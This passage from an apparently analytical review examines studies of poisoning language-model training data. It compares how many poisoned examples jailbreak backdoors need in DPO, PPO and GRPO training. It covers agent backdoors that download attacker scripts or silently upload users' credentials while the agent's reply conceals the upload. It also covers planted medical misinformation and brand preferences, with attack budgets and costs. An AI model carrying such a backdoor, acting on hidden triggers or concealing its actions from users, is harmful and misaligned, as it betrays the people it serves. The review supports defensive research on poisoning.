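Pathmanathan and colleagues later reported that DPO needed only 0.5% when the attacker chose the pairs carefully. With randomly chosen pairs, they found that it needed 4% to 5%, the same as PPO, so the lower figure doesn't show that DPO is ten times easier to poison. (Their side-by-side test of the two methods used 10%, where both attacks work, so it couldn't have revealed a difference in the minimum.) To choose the pairs, the attacker first trains a clean copy of the model with DPO, ranks the pairs by the margin *m*,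 and flips the ones with the highest margins. By the formula above, these pairs have the most influence on training once flipped.

The 0.5% figure looks optimistic even for selected pairs. After five passes of DPO, a clean reward model scored the harmfulness of responses with and without the trigger. The table gives the gap between the two, and a larger gap means a stronger backdoor.

| Model | 213 selected pairs (0.5%) | 425 selected pairs (1%) | 1,701 random pairs (4%) |
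|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

By this measure, 213 selected pairs were less effective than the random attack on all three models, and 425 were about as effective or more so. The claim for 0.5% fits best with another measure, GPT-4's ratings of how harmful Llama's responses were on a scale of 1 to 5. After five passes, 0.5% selected and 4% random scored almost the same (3.42 and 3.43). After two passes, however, 0.5% selected scored only 2.09, compared with 1.99 for 0.5% random. A fairer summary is that selection cuts the number of pairs needed about fourfold.

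Muhamed and colleagues found that the choice of examples matters in a similar way in supervised fine-tuning. With preference data, few real attackers could exploit this, because they would need the developer's model and its clean preference data. A substitute model may not help much, since the best pairs for Llama hardly overlapped with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of their top pairs with each other. Rando and Tramèr also gained no consistent advantage against a reward model by choosing the most harmful conversations to poison.

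An attack with a trigger needs far fewer poisoned pairs. Without one, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the preference pairs, more than 10,000, even when they chose which pairs to flip.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models, mainly with DPO. They poisoned 3% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen brand or political subject, and 5% to make responses worse in some respect, such as helpfulness. They chose these rates for the experiments, so the results don't show the minimum an attack needs. In a smaller test on harmlessness, the attack worked with all five preference-training methods. The harmlessness score fell by 22.7 points with DPO and by 15.9 with IPO, a variant less prone to overfitting.

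They also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% for the brand attack and found that the logarithm of the success rate rose linearly with the poison rate. Their equations suggest that a small amount of poison does almost nothing, contrary to their conclusion that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially. For Llama-3-8B and one car brand, the fitted line is log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41, where *f* is how often the brand appears and *r* is the poison rate. That gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%, so most of the effect comes between 3% and 5%. Brand mentions are a different goal from harmful compliance, but this curve is a reason not to extrapolate from a high poison rate to a low one.

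### DPO poison alone

Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the same dataset in 2026, again choosing the pairs at random. With clean instruction data, their smallest model (Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters) complied with 92.8% of triggered harmful requests after DPO with 1.5% poison (about 638 pairs) and with all of them at 2% (about 851 pairs).

This is less than half the budget Pathmanathan and colleagues reported for random poisoning. The results don't conflict, because the earlier team tested nothing between 1% and 4%, where the new figures fall. The teams also measured success differently. Sanderson and colleagues counted a bare offer to help, while Pathmanathan and colleagues used a clean reward model, which gives more weight to how harmful the response is.

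Random pairs are inefficient poison because many of them do little to train compliance. Sanderson and colleagues print two flipped pairs as examples, and neither contains a response that gives harmful help. In HH-RLHF, the choice is often between a vague response and a slightly better one. An annotator who wrote prompts for the attack and ranked two clearly different responses might need fewer pairs, though nobody has tested this with DPO.

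None of these teams varied the amount of clean preference data, so it is unclear whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share determines success. In Olmo 3's larger preference dataset, 851 pairs would be 0.33%, and 2% would be about 5,200 pairs. Most of Olmo 3's labels depend on which of two models wrote the response, so an attacker who only contributes prompts could insert a trigger in the prompts but couldn't swap the labels.

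### Splitting the poison between two datasets

The team's main claim is that poison works better when the attacker splits it between instruction data and preference data. They compare strategies whose poisoning rates add up to 1.5%, but the rates are percentages of different bases, 4,500 refusals and 42,537 preference pairs, so the number of poisoned examples varies between strategies. The table converts the percentages to numbers of examples for the smallest model.

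| Poisoned instruction examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Total | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 638 (1.5%) | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0 | 851 (2%) | 851 | 100% |
| 22 (0.5%) | 425 (1%) | 447 | 100% |
| 90 (2%) | 213 (0.5%) | 303 | 60.8% |

Splitting the poison between instruction and preference data still takes fewer examples, and the difference is larger than the percentages suggest. The split attack reached 100% with 447 poisoned examples, about 30% fewer than the 638 that reached 92.8% in preference data alone. Reaching 100% with preference data alone took 851 pairs, about twice as many as the split attack, so each of its 22 instruction examples replaced roughly 19 preference pairs.

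The team calls the attack in the last row the greater budget, but it has the fewest poisoned pairs in the table, and its success rate may be lower just for that reason. We can't tell whether that split was bad without a test of 303 pairs in preference data alone. All four results also come from a single small model tested on 250 prompts.

An attacker who splits the poison needs access to two datasets. In the experiments behind these figures, both sets of poison also used the same trigger. Sanderson and colleagues describe the threat as multiple attackers collaborating, but the benefit of splitting the poison largely disappeared when they gave two independent attackers different triggers. They tested this on Llama-3 8B with 1% poison in each dataset and scored the responses with a clean reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful responses. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger,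 0.44 with the instruction-data trigger and −5.23 with the preference-data trigger. Using both triggers gave about the same score as the preference-data trigger alone. Two attackers who independently poison the same developer's data therefore pose much less of a combined threat than one attacker with access to both datasets.

### PPO poison works only in combination

Poisoning only the reward model left the attack success rate after PPO near zero, even with 5% of the preference pairs (about 2,130) flipped. Also poisoning 90 instruction examples made the attack work on Llama-3 8B and on Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the Llama model, 22 poisoned instruction examples were enough to make triggered responses clearly more harmful. The attack failed on the smallest Qwen3 model even with 10% of its preference pairs poisoned.

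The most plausible explanation is the shortage of harmful responses described above. After poisoned instruction tuning, the model already complies when it sees the trigger, so the corrupted reward model has harmful responses to reward from the start of PPO. This would explain why a few dozen instruction examples are enough when thousands of preference pairs are not. It doesn't explain why the smallest model is resistant, since its instruction-data backdoor also worked before PPO. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this resistance to the model's limited capacity.

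Rando and Tramèr's attack succeeded with 5%, but they had also included the poisoned data in their instruction tuning, "out of simplicity". Their main result is therefore also for a combined attack and doesn't contradict the newer one. However, they say in a footnote that clean instruction data doesn't prevent the attack, which does conflict with the newer result. The models and training settings differed. Sanderson and colleagues had trained theirs on thousands of explicit refusals before PPO, which probably left fewer harmful responses for the reward model to reward. If a developer's instruction data is clean, 5% looks like the least an attacker would need, and it may not be enough.

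The comparison between DPO and PPO isn't perfectly controlled. Sanderson and colleagues updated the whole model in DPO but only a LoRA adapter in PPO, and PPO's KL coefficient was three times as large. Both choices may affect how much training changes the model. Still, a few hundred pairs were enough for DPO, while more than 2,000 achieved nothing through PPO alone, and a difference in this direction is what we would expect from the two objectives.

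### Three stages in a row

Some developers use both methods, so Sanderson and colleagues also tested instruction tuning followed by DPO and then PPO. They poisoned 5% of the reward model's data in every case and varied which other data they poisoned.

Clean DPO removed the backdoor learned from the instruction data, so PPO had few harmful responses left to reward. When the instruction data was clean but the DPO data was poisoned, the backdoor lasted through PPO, and responses with the trigger were clearly more harmful than those without it. Poisoning all three stages also produced a strong attack. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3 8B and Qwen3-8B.

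The PPO stage was always poisoned, so these experiments didn't test whether a backdoor planted during DPO would survive clean PPO. Clean PPO removed the backdoor planted through instruction data, and it might do the same here. If so, an attacker who could poison only the DPO data would succeed mainly against developers who do no further training on refusals.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

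For reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, a common algorithm is GRPO. The program rewards each answer in a group of attempts at the same problem, for example with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Training then uses the relative score of each answer:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO makes an answer more likely if its advantage *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative. No person or reward model compares two responses, so there are no preference labels to flip. Sanderson and colleagues correctly conclude that GRPO is robust to poisoned preference data by construction, but this rules out only one kind of poisoning.

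The attacker can still poison the problems. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a jailbreak backdoor without changing the checking program, by adding 200 poisoned prompts to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000 math, science and coding tasks. The poisoned prompts are written so that the model earns the reward for a correct answer only if it also complies with a harmful request.

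GRPO makes such an attack easier than the PPO example above might suggest, because it amplifies rare successes. If one of eight answers earns the reward, its relative score is 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight refuse and earn nothing, their scores are equal and the model has no reward signal to learn from. An occasional harmful answer is therefore enough for the attack to start working, and Guo and colleagues found that safety-trained models produce some when sampled enough times.

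Attack success rates for five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters rose from 9–25% before training on the mixed data to 61–76% after. A prompt counted as a success if any of eight responses was harmful, so the rate for a single response would be lower. Without the trigger, the models were about as safe as models trained on clean tasks and scored about as well on those tasks.

As in the fine-tuning experiments, changing the amount of clean data made little difference when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. If that held for Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, 200 prompts could be enough even though they would make up 0.12% to 0.19% of the total, but the experiments covered a much smaller range of dataset sizes. The team also selected the 200 prompts for effectiveness, and unselected ones worked less well.

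Guo and colleagues compared this attack with poisoning in supervised fine-tuning and in PPO. About 50 fine-tuning examples matched the effect of 200 reinforcement-learning prompts, and the PPO attack was the weakest. This ranking agrees with the other evidence, but the team trained only on poisoned data for the comparison. Their PPO attack also needed a reward model trained on data with 5% of the pairs flipped, so it required more poisoned data than the prompts alone.

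The backdoor from reinforcement learning generalized further than the one from fine-tuning. On harmful software-agent tasks unlike the poisoned examples, its success rate was 82%, compared with 39% for a fine-tuning attack with the same number of examples. Rando and Tramèr had similarly found that their PPO backdoor extended to topics outside the poisoned data, while instruction tuning on the same data did not produce a general backdoor. This is probably because fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate particular answers, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any response that meets the condition.

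This attack is harder to hide, however. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it needs long instructions as a trigger, which a filter could detect more easily than a short phrase. The poisoned prompts also contain harmful requests, which are out of place in a collection of mathematics problems. Reviewers expect such requests in preference data about harmlessness, where the only signs of poisoning are a few extra words and a label on the wrong response.

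## Running an attacker's command

A jailbreak backdoor makes a model produce harmful text for someone who asks for it. A backdoor in an agent, which is a language model connected to a program that runs its commands, can harm the agent's own user. If a trigger makes the model write an attacker's command, the program runs it on the user's computer.

Two 2026 studies planted backdoors of this kind in Qwen3 models, and both included a model with 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues put about 500,000 poisoned documents into pretraining data. Pallakonda and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data and found that about 1,000 conversations could be enough. The 500-fold gap is a poor measure of the difference between the stages, because the studies defined success differently, assumed attackers with different capabilities, and only the second came close to finding the minimum number of examples needed.

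### From poisoned web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as a terminal agent: more than 140,000 instruction examples (nearly half about terminal commands), 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks. The attacker's command downloads a script from a fixed web address and runs it, so the attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the model again.

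The ordinary-text trigger was a file path containing a company's name. The other trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The poisoned documents contained either prose stating that the trigger calls for the command or a dialogue in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command.

The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command, measured after all post-training and averaged over three training runs. The share of individual attempts that contained the command is in parentheses.

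| Model size | Ordinary text, stated rule | Ordinary text, dialogue | Rare string, stated rule | Rare string, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 2.1% (0.1%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (10.9%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (50.9%) | 3.2% (0.1%) | 10.5% (1.8%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

Larger models were easier to backdoor on average, but chance made results vary widely among models of the same size. The three 1.7-billion-parameter models averaged 51.9%, with individual results ranging from 24% to 84%.

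The ordinary-text trigger looks about nine times as effective as the rare string in the largest model, but the gap may partly reflect differences in the test prompts. With the file path, users asked the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a natural way to do that. With the rare string, the team deliberately left out requests to download or install anything, because such requests might have brought out the command even without the trigger.

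Models trained without poison never produced the command on any prompt, so the poison is the cause. How much the path contributes is less clear. The team tested poisoned models without the trigger on ordinary shell tasks, but they describe no test with a setup request that mentions another company's path. If a poisoned model runs the command on most setup requests, the backdoor is more dangerous than it looks, but also much easier to notice.

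Right after instruction tuning, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% with paths it had never seen and 92.2% with paths from the poisoned data, so it hadn't simply memorized the paths.

### Why stating a rule worked better than showing a dialogue

Hu and colleagues suggest that a poisoned dialogue teaches the model a habit of giving a certain reply to a certain kind of message, while a poisoned document that states a rule teaches it something more like a fact. Instruction tuning replaces the habit by presenting tens of thousands of similar messages with proper replies, five times each. Clean examples also show the agent how to use a terminal, but none of them states that the rule is false, so the model can still act on it later. The idea came from earlier work at Anthropic, in which models trained on invented documents came to treat the documents' claims as true.

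This is plausible and agrees with the earlier evidence that later training mostly removes what it contradicts, but the measurements don't establish it. Success with dialogue poison was already close to zero at the end of pretraining, before any clean example could have overwritten anything. That score isn't very informative either, because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. The poisoned dialogues came in 32 other formats. Testing the pretrained model in one of those would show whether it had learned the backdoor and then lost it, or had never learned a version that carries over to a new format.

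Variety is another possible reason. The team generated each document from one of 10,000 topics and a style, using 50 styles for the stated rules and 20 for the dialogues. That allows 500,000 combinations for the rules and 200,000 for the dialogues. A model trained on the same association in more settings may learn it in a more general form.

### Smaller pretraining budgets

The team chose the 0.1% poisoning rate, so the main results don't show the minimum rate that works. They also tried smaller poisoning budgets, with one training run for each. They still trained the largest model on 100 billion tokens, and gave the smaller models less text in proportion to their size. The table shows the results for the rare string with stated rules, again after all post-training.

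| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |

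The attack's success doesn't clearly rise with the number of poisoned documents. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents worked slightly better than 50,000, which the team puts down to chance. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 50,000 documents worked as well as 500,000 in the larger one. The attack also worked better there than in any of the three models of the same size in the main experiment, which had ten times as much poison and scored between 0.3% and 9.4%. Those three models trained on 2.5 times as much text, so clean data may dilute this kind of poison, but the difference may also be luck, since there was only a single run.

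The drop from 20.0% to about 1% in the largest model also somewhat overstates the defense's effect, because the last row reports the best of three runs with that budget. The worst scored 3.8%.

The gap in the evidence is far wider for the ordinary-text trigger, which is the one to worry about. The team tested the largest model with only two amounts: 250 documents, which had no effect, and 500,000. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents left no backdoor by the end of post-training. The minimum for the 92.7% attack, or one nearly as effective, could be several thousand documents or several hundred thousand.

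These runs also don't establish how many poisoned documents an attacker would need in a full-sized training set. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, 500,000 would also be enough for Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens, but if it depends on their share of the training data, the attacker would need about 30 million. Both figures include only documents that reach training. Hu and colleagues added their poisoned documents to text that had already been filtered, so an attacker who posts pages on the web would have to post more.

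### 161 fine-tuning runs

Pallakonda and colleagues started from a finished model that could already use tools. They took several thousand conversations about software engineering, written by other models, and made two copies of each. In the poisoned copy, the system message (the standing instructions that come before the user's request) contains a year the attacker chose, and the agent makes an extra tool call that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. The clean copy has an earlier year and lacks that call. The copies are otherwise identical, including the agent's reply, which doesn't mention the upload.

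After training on 3,181 such pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model made the upload on 99.6% of triggered requests and 0.3% of others. It usually also did the work the user had asked for, and its replies never mentioned the upload when it was tested at its most predictable setting. This silence did not have to be rewarded, because the model learned it from replies copied from the clean conversations.

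The team trained the model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests, which it did in 63 runs. All of those runs had at least 750 poisoned examples. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples but was still unreliable. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

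The team concludes that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. The stronger evidence for this is that the backdoor needed at least 750 poisoned examples at every level of clean data, though those levels span only a factor of four. The team also argues that grouping the runs by share gives "no steady trend at all", which is too strong. The backdoor installed in none of the 18 runs with the lowest shares and in all 4 with the highest, and the success rate rose in between except for one dip.

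The floor may partly come from the way the team ran the test, which used only the agent's single most probable output for each request. Every dataset had at least 795 clean examples, so the clean copies were in the majority whenever there were fewer than 750 poisoned ones. On those datasets, a model that had learned to make the upload but ignored the year would give the upload a probability close to the poison's share of the data, which is below one half. Its most probable output would always be the clean one, so the test would record a success rate of zero even though the model had learned half of the backdoor.

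When poison outnumbers clean data, the same model should upload credentials on every request, with or without the trigger, and the results were close to this. With 795 clean examples, the installed models uploaded credentials on a median of 94% of untriggered requests. The median was 86% with 1,193 clean examples, 13% with 1,591, and 0.5% or less with 1,988 or more. Of the 36 installed models with at least as much clean data as poison, 31 uploaded credentials on no more than 2% of untriggered requests, compared with 7 of the other 27.

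An attacker who plants 1,000 poisoned conversations therefore needs at least 1,000 clean ones to keep the backdoor hidden. The clean ones might come from a company's own agent transcripts. But every clean example in these runs came from the same pool as the poisoned ones, so the runs don't show whether unrelated clean conversations would work as well.

### Examples, tokens and unequal tests

| | Poisoned pretraining | Poisoned fine-tuning |
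|---|---|---|
| Study | Hu and colleagues | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Poisoned examples | About 500,000 | About 1,000 |
| Poisoned tokens | 100 million | At most 4.1 million |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 2 |
| Trigger | File path or rare string | Year in the system message |
| Test | At least one success in 32 attempts | One attempt, most probable output |
| Clean training afterwards | Instruction tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | None |
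| Attacker's access | Adds text to the corpus | Runs the training |

The fine-tuning attack used about 500 times fewer examples than the pretraining attack and, judging from the published details, at least 24 times fewer tokens. The poisoned web documents averaged only about 200 tokens. The team cut the fine-tuning conversations off at 4,096 tokens, so 1,000 of them contain at most 4.1 million. Most were probably much shorter, which would make the gap in tokens larger.

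The gap would be wider if both attacks were held to the fine-tuning study's stricter test. The best of the 4-billion-parameter models with poisoned pretraining data produced the command in only 62% of single attempts, so its backdoor would not count as installed under that test. Those attempts were random samples, though, and the model's most probable output might have done better. The fine-tuning run with a 23% success rate counts as a failure, although it worked far more often than the rare string, which worked in 1.8% of attempts after pretraining. If the fine-tuning team had allowed 32 random attempts, they might well have found backdoors with fewer than 750 examples.

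In the fine-tuning study, however, the attacker trains and publishes the model, and so controls the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and the mix of clean and poisoned examples. Someone who slips conversations into another company's dataset controls none of these. The sweep used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so 1,000 examples could work for that attacker too, but they might not be enough if the company uses a lower learning rate or makes only one pass.

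The effect of later training is harder to judge. Only the pretraining backdoor had to survive later training, and it might have needed fewer documents otherwise. However, DPO and reinforcement learning hardly affected the attack with the file path, and there are signs that agent backdoors from fine-tuning are also durable. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early attack called BadAgent whose success rate barely fell when researchers fine-tuned the agent again on clean data. If this holds more generally, a fine-tuning attack would need only a little more poison to survive later clean training.

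The fine-tuning stage itself gives an attacker an advantage, because the attacker starts from a finished agent that has already been trained to make tool calls when they are appropriate. A pretraining attacker has to plant a command in a model that has never acted as an agent, then rely on the developer to train it to use tools.

### Do complex goals need more poison?

Souly and colleagues left open whether teaching a model complex behaviors takes more poisoned documents than teaching it to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns against assuming that 250 poisoned documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

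For pretraining, the best evidence comes from comparing the dialogue poison of Hu and colleagues with the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues, whose method they followed. The set-ups were similar, with the same amount of text and a 0.1% poison rate. After post-training, the gibberish attack still worked in up to 100% of triggered responses. The dialogue poison, when triggered by a rare string, produced the attacker's command in essentially none, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

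So the attacker's goal makes a large difference at this stage, but its complexity is only one possible reason. Any nonsense counts as gibberish, whereas the command has to contain the attacker's exact address. The clean instruction data also contains many terminal commands, which compete with the attacker's, but nothing that competes with gibberish. A complex behavior might need fewer poisoned examples than a simple one if later training contradicts only the simple one.

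In fine-tuning, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German, and a few dozen made a Llama model comply with harmful requests. The credential upload needed roughly 10 to 20 times as many. All three backdoors were tested immediately after fine-tuning, but the models, triggers and training settings differed. The upload probably needed more examples because the model had to memorize an address it had never seen and add the upload call to whatever else it was doing, while the other two backdoors relied on things the model could already do.

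The number of training steps that include poison doesn't explain the gap. Two passes over 700 poisoned and 3,181 clean conversations in batches of 32 take about 240 steps, nearly all of which include some poison. GPT-3.5-turbo saw each of the 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the German switch once, so at most 90 steps included poison.

A complicated trigger can increase the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, even when the behavior is trivial. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to output one fixed phrase and made only the trigger harder. When the prompt had to contain all of several strings, the attack needed more examples as the number of strings grew. In another test, the prompt was a list of 16 numbers, and the trigger was a high value at one secret position. The table shows how well the models told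 triggered lists from untriggered ones; guessing would give 50%.

| Triggered training examples | Accuracy on new lists, across four models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 52% |
| 100 | 53% to 62% |
| 1,000 | 68% to 83% |
| 10,000 | 86% to 94% |

When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers through a secret formula, the models performed no better than chance, even with 10,000 triggered examples. They had memorized many of the training lists but had not learned the formula.

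Kaneko gives a general argument for why this has to happen. Suppose poisoned training produces a model that misses a share *a* of triggered prompts and misfires on a share *b* of the others. That model is then a classifier for the trigger, with an overall error of

*a* × P(trigger) + *b* × P(no trigger)

Installing a backdoor that fires only when it should is therefore the same task as learning its trigger from examples. If a trigger takes thousands of examples to learn, an attacker needs thousands to plant it, and poisoned labels can't install a trigger that no practical method can learn. This argument applies only to the trigger, not to how hard the command itself is to learn.

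Behaviors with several steps also seem to need more poisoned examples. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model to jump to a different problem partway through its reasoning. Single jumps became more frequent almost in line with the number of poisoned examples, reaching about 64% with 210 of them. Chains of several jumps were sporadic and did not increase steadily with the number of poisoned examples. Even when poison made up 17.4% of the data, the attack changed the final answer, which is the result that matters to an attacker, in at most 14% of cases.

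The number of extra poisoned examples needed may shrink as models grow. With the same poison, the rate for the command backdoor with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not test models of that size.

Both commands were also fixed strings, which a model can memorize. A coding agent that adds a different security hole to each program it edits would have to learn a skill. The Sleeper Agents models, which wrote exploitable code when they saw a trigger, come closest to this, but no one has measured the minimum number of poisoned examples they need.

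## Changed opinions and false facts

A company might want chatbots to recommend its printers, and a political group might want them to repeat a false claim about a vaccine. Attacks with these goals usually have no trigger, because the attacker wants to reach everyone who asks. The poisoned examples must also compete with other training data about printers and vaccines, a problem that backdoors mostly avoid.

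This suggests that the poison budget should depend on the poison's share of the text about the topic. A language model learns to predict each continuation about as often as it occurs. If *c* clean passages answer a question truthfully and *p* poisoned ones answer it falsely, a model that matched those frequencies exactly would give the false answer with probability

*p* / (*p* + *c*)

To get the false answer a share *s* of the time, the attacker would need

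*p* = *c* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

poisoned passages. A developer who doubles the amount of web text roughly doubles *c*, and therefore doubles the number of poisoned passages needed. For a backdoor, *c* is close to zero, which fits the near-constant counts for triggered attacks.

### A common topic and a rare one

Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in pretraining data for a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. They looked at 60 medical topics, with an average of well over 200,000 mentions each, according to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. A rare topic, such as a small company, might have 200 (a made-up figure for comparison). If every mention counted as one clean passage, the formula would give these budgets:

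| Share of passages that are false | Poisoned passages, common topic | Poisoned passages, rare topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,020 | 2 |
| 10% | 22,222 | 22 |
| 50% | 200,000 | 200 |
| 90% | 1.8 million | 1,800 |

The common topic takes a thousand times as much poison. Topics with very little text about them are the natural targets, and Tech Policy Press' *How to manage misinformation in large language models* calls them "data voids".

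Alber and colleagues had an effect on the subject of vaccines with very little poisoned data, although this arithmetic suggests it should take a lot. They replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. A model wrote the 2,000 articles this required, each about 500 tokens long, for $5, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage by the team quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

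Two thousand poisoned articles are only about 1% of 200,000 mentions, yet Kowatek reports that over 7% of answers were harmful. One reason may be that most passages that mention a vaccine don't address the particular false claim, so the clean passages that counter it are far fewer than the total mentions. A poisoned article can also repeat the claim several times.

The clean model also gave some harmful answers. If the 4.8% increase is in percentage points and both figures describe the same model, a little over 2% of answers were harmful before the attack. If the increase is relative, the poison added only about a third of a percentage point.

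When poison made up 0.01% of tokens, over 10% of answers were harmful. Cutting the poison by 90%, to 0.001% of tokens, reduced harmful answers by only about a third. The researchers looked for the smallest amount that would still have an effect and didn't find a lower limit.

They also calculated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They held the poison at 0.001% of the tokens, which assumes that the attack's success depends on the poison's share of the training data. On the same assumption, poisoning Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 119,000 articles and cost roughly $300. If success depends on the number of articles instead, 2,000 would still be enough.

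### True and false versions of the same fact

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters only on a mix of true and false statements about 52 items, such as the capital of France. The false statements gave a plausible wrong answer (Marseille), and both kinds ranged in style from encyclopedia entries to forum posts.

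| Share of statements that were false | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

These rates are lower than the formula predicts, partly because a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. Leaving those out, between 36% and 51% of the remaining answers were false when the statements were evenly split. The models had also learned the right answers in their original pretraining, so the true side had a head start. (The paper's abstract says that 50% to 100% poison turned over 55% of answers false, but the detailed results show this only from 90% upwards.)

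The experiment is weaker evidence for the share argument than it looks. Every run took 12,000 training steps, so a higher share of false statements also meant a higher number of them. To separate the effects of share and number, a researcher would have to keep the number of false statements fixed and add true ones.

However, simple, common facts shifted more than specialized ones, although the training mixture was the same for both. If clean text from the original pretraining protected a fact, common facts should have shifted less. Perhaps facts with short, concrete answers are easier to change, whether from true to false or from false to true.

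The average effect over all the facts rises smoothly with the share of poison, but during training the models held a stable preference for a long time and then switched quickly. When all the statements were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. An attacker targeting a single fact may therefore face a threshold.

### Brand preferences in pretraining

One set of experiments on brand comparisons gives a better test because it varied both the share of poison and the size of the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 40 tokens per parameter. The largest model's dataset was therefore 20 times the size of the smallest model's. The poison was short questions and answers that favored one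 of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault, and each model's poison covered only one pair.

The team scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without poison scored between 51% and 57%, which is close to no preference. The table lists the poison rates as token counts and sorts the runs by those counts. Both shifts are in percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

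| Model size | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 0.001% | 60,000 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
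| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 260 million | 0.01% | 1.0 million | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 150 million | 0.1% | 6.0 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 0.1% | 10.4 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28.4 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
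| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The shift after pretraining closely tracks the number of poisoned tokens, regardless of their share of the data. With about 260,000 to 284,000 poisoned tokens, the smallest model shifted by 9.5 points and the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, although the poison rate was ten times lower in the larger model's data. With 2.6 to 2.8 million, the two models again shifted by similar amounts.

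This is the opposite of what the share argument implies, but the models grew along with the data, as in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, and that could hide any dilution. One pair of results may show dilution, since 600,000 tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11.2.

The choice of question probably matters too. Many web pages mention Citroën and Renault, but few say which is better on rough roads, and the clean models' scores suggest that they had learned almost nothing about it from ordinary text. For a question like this, *c* is small even though both brands are well known. So the share argument may still hold if the share is measured only within text that answers the attacker's exact question.

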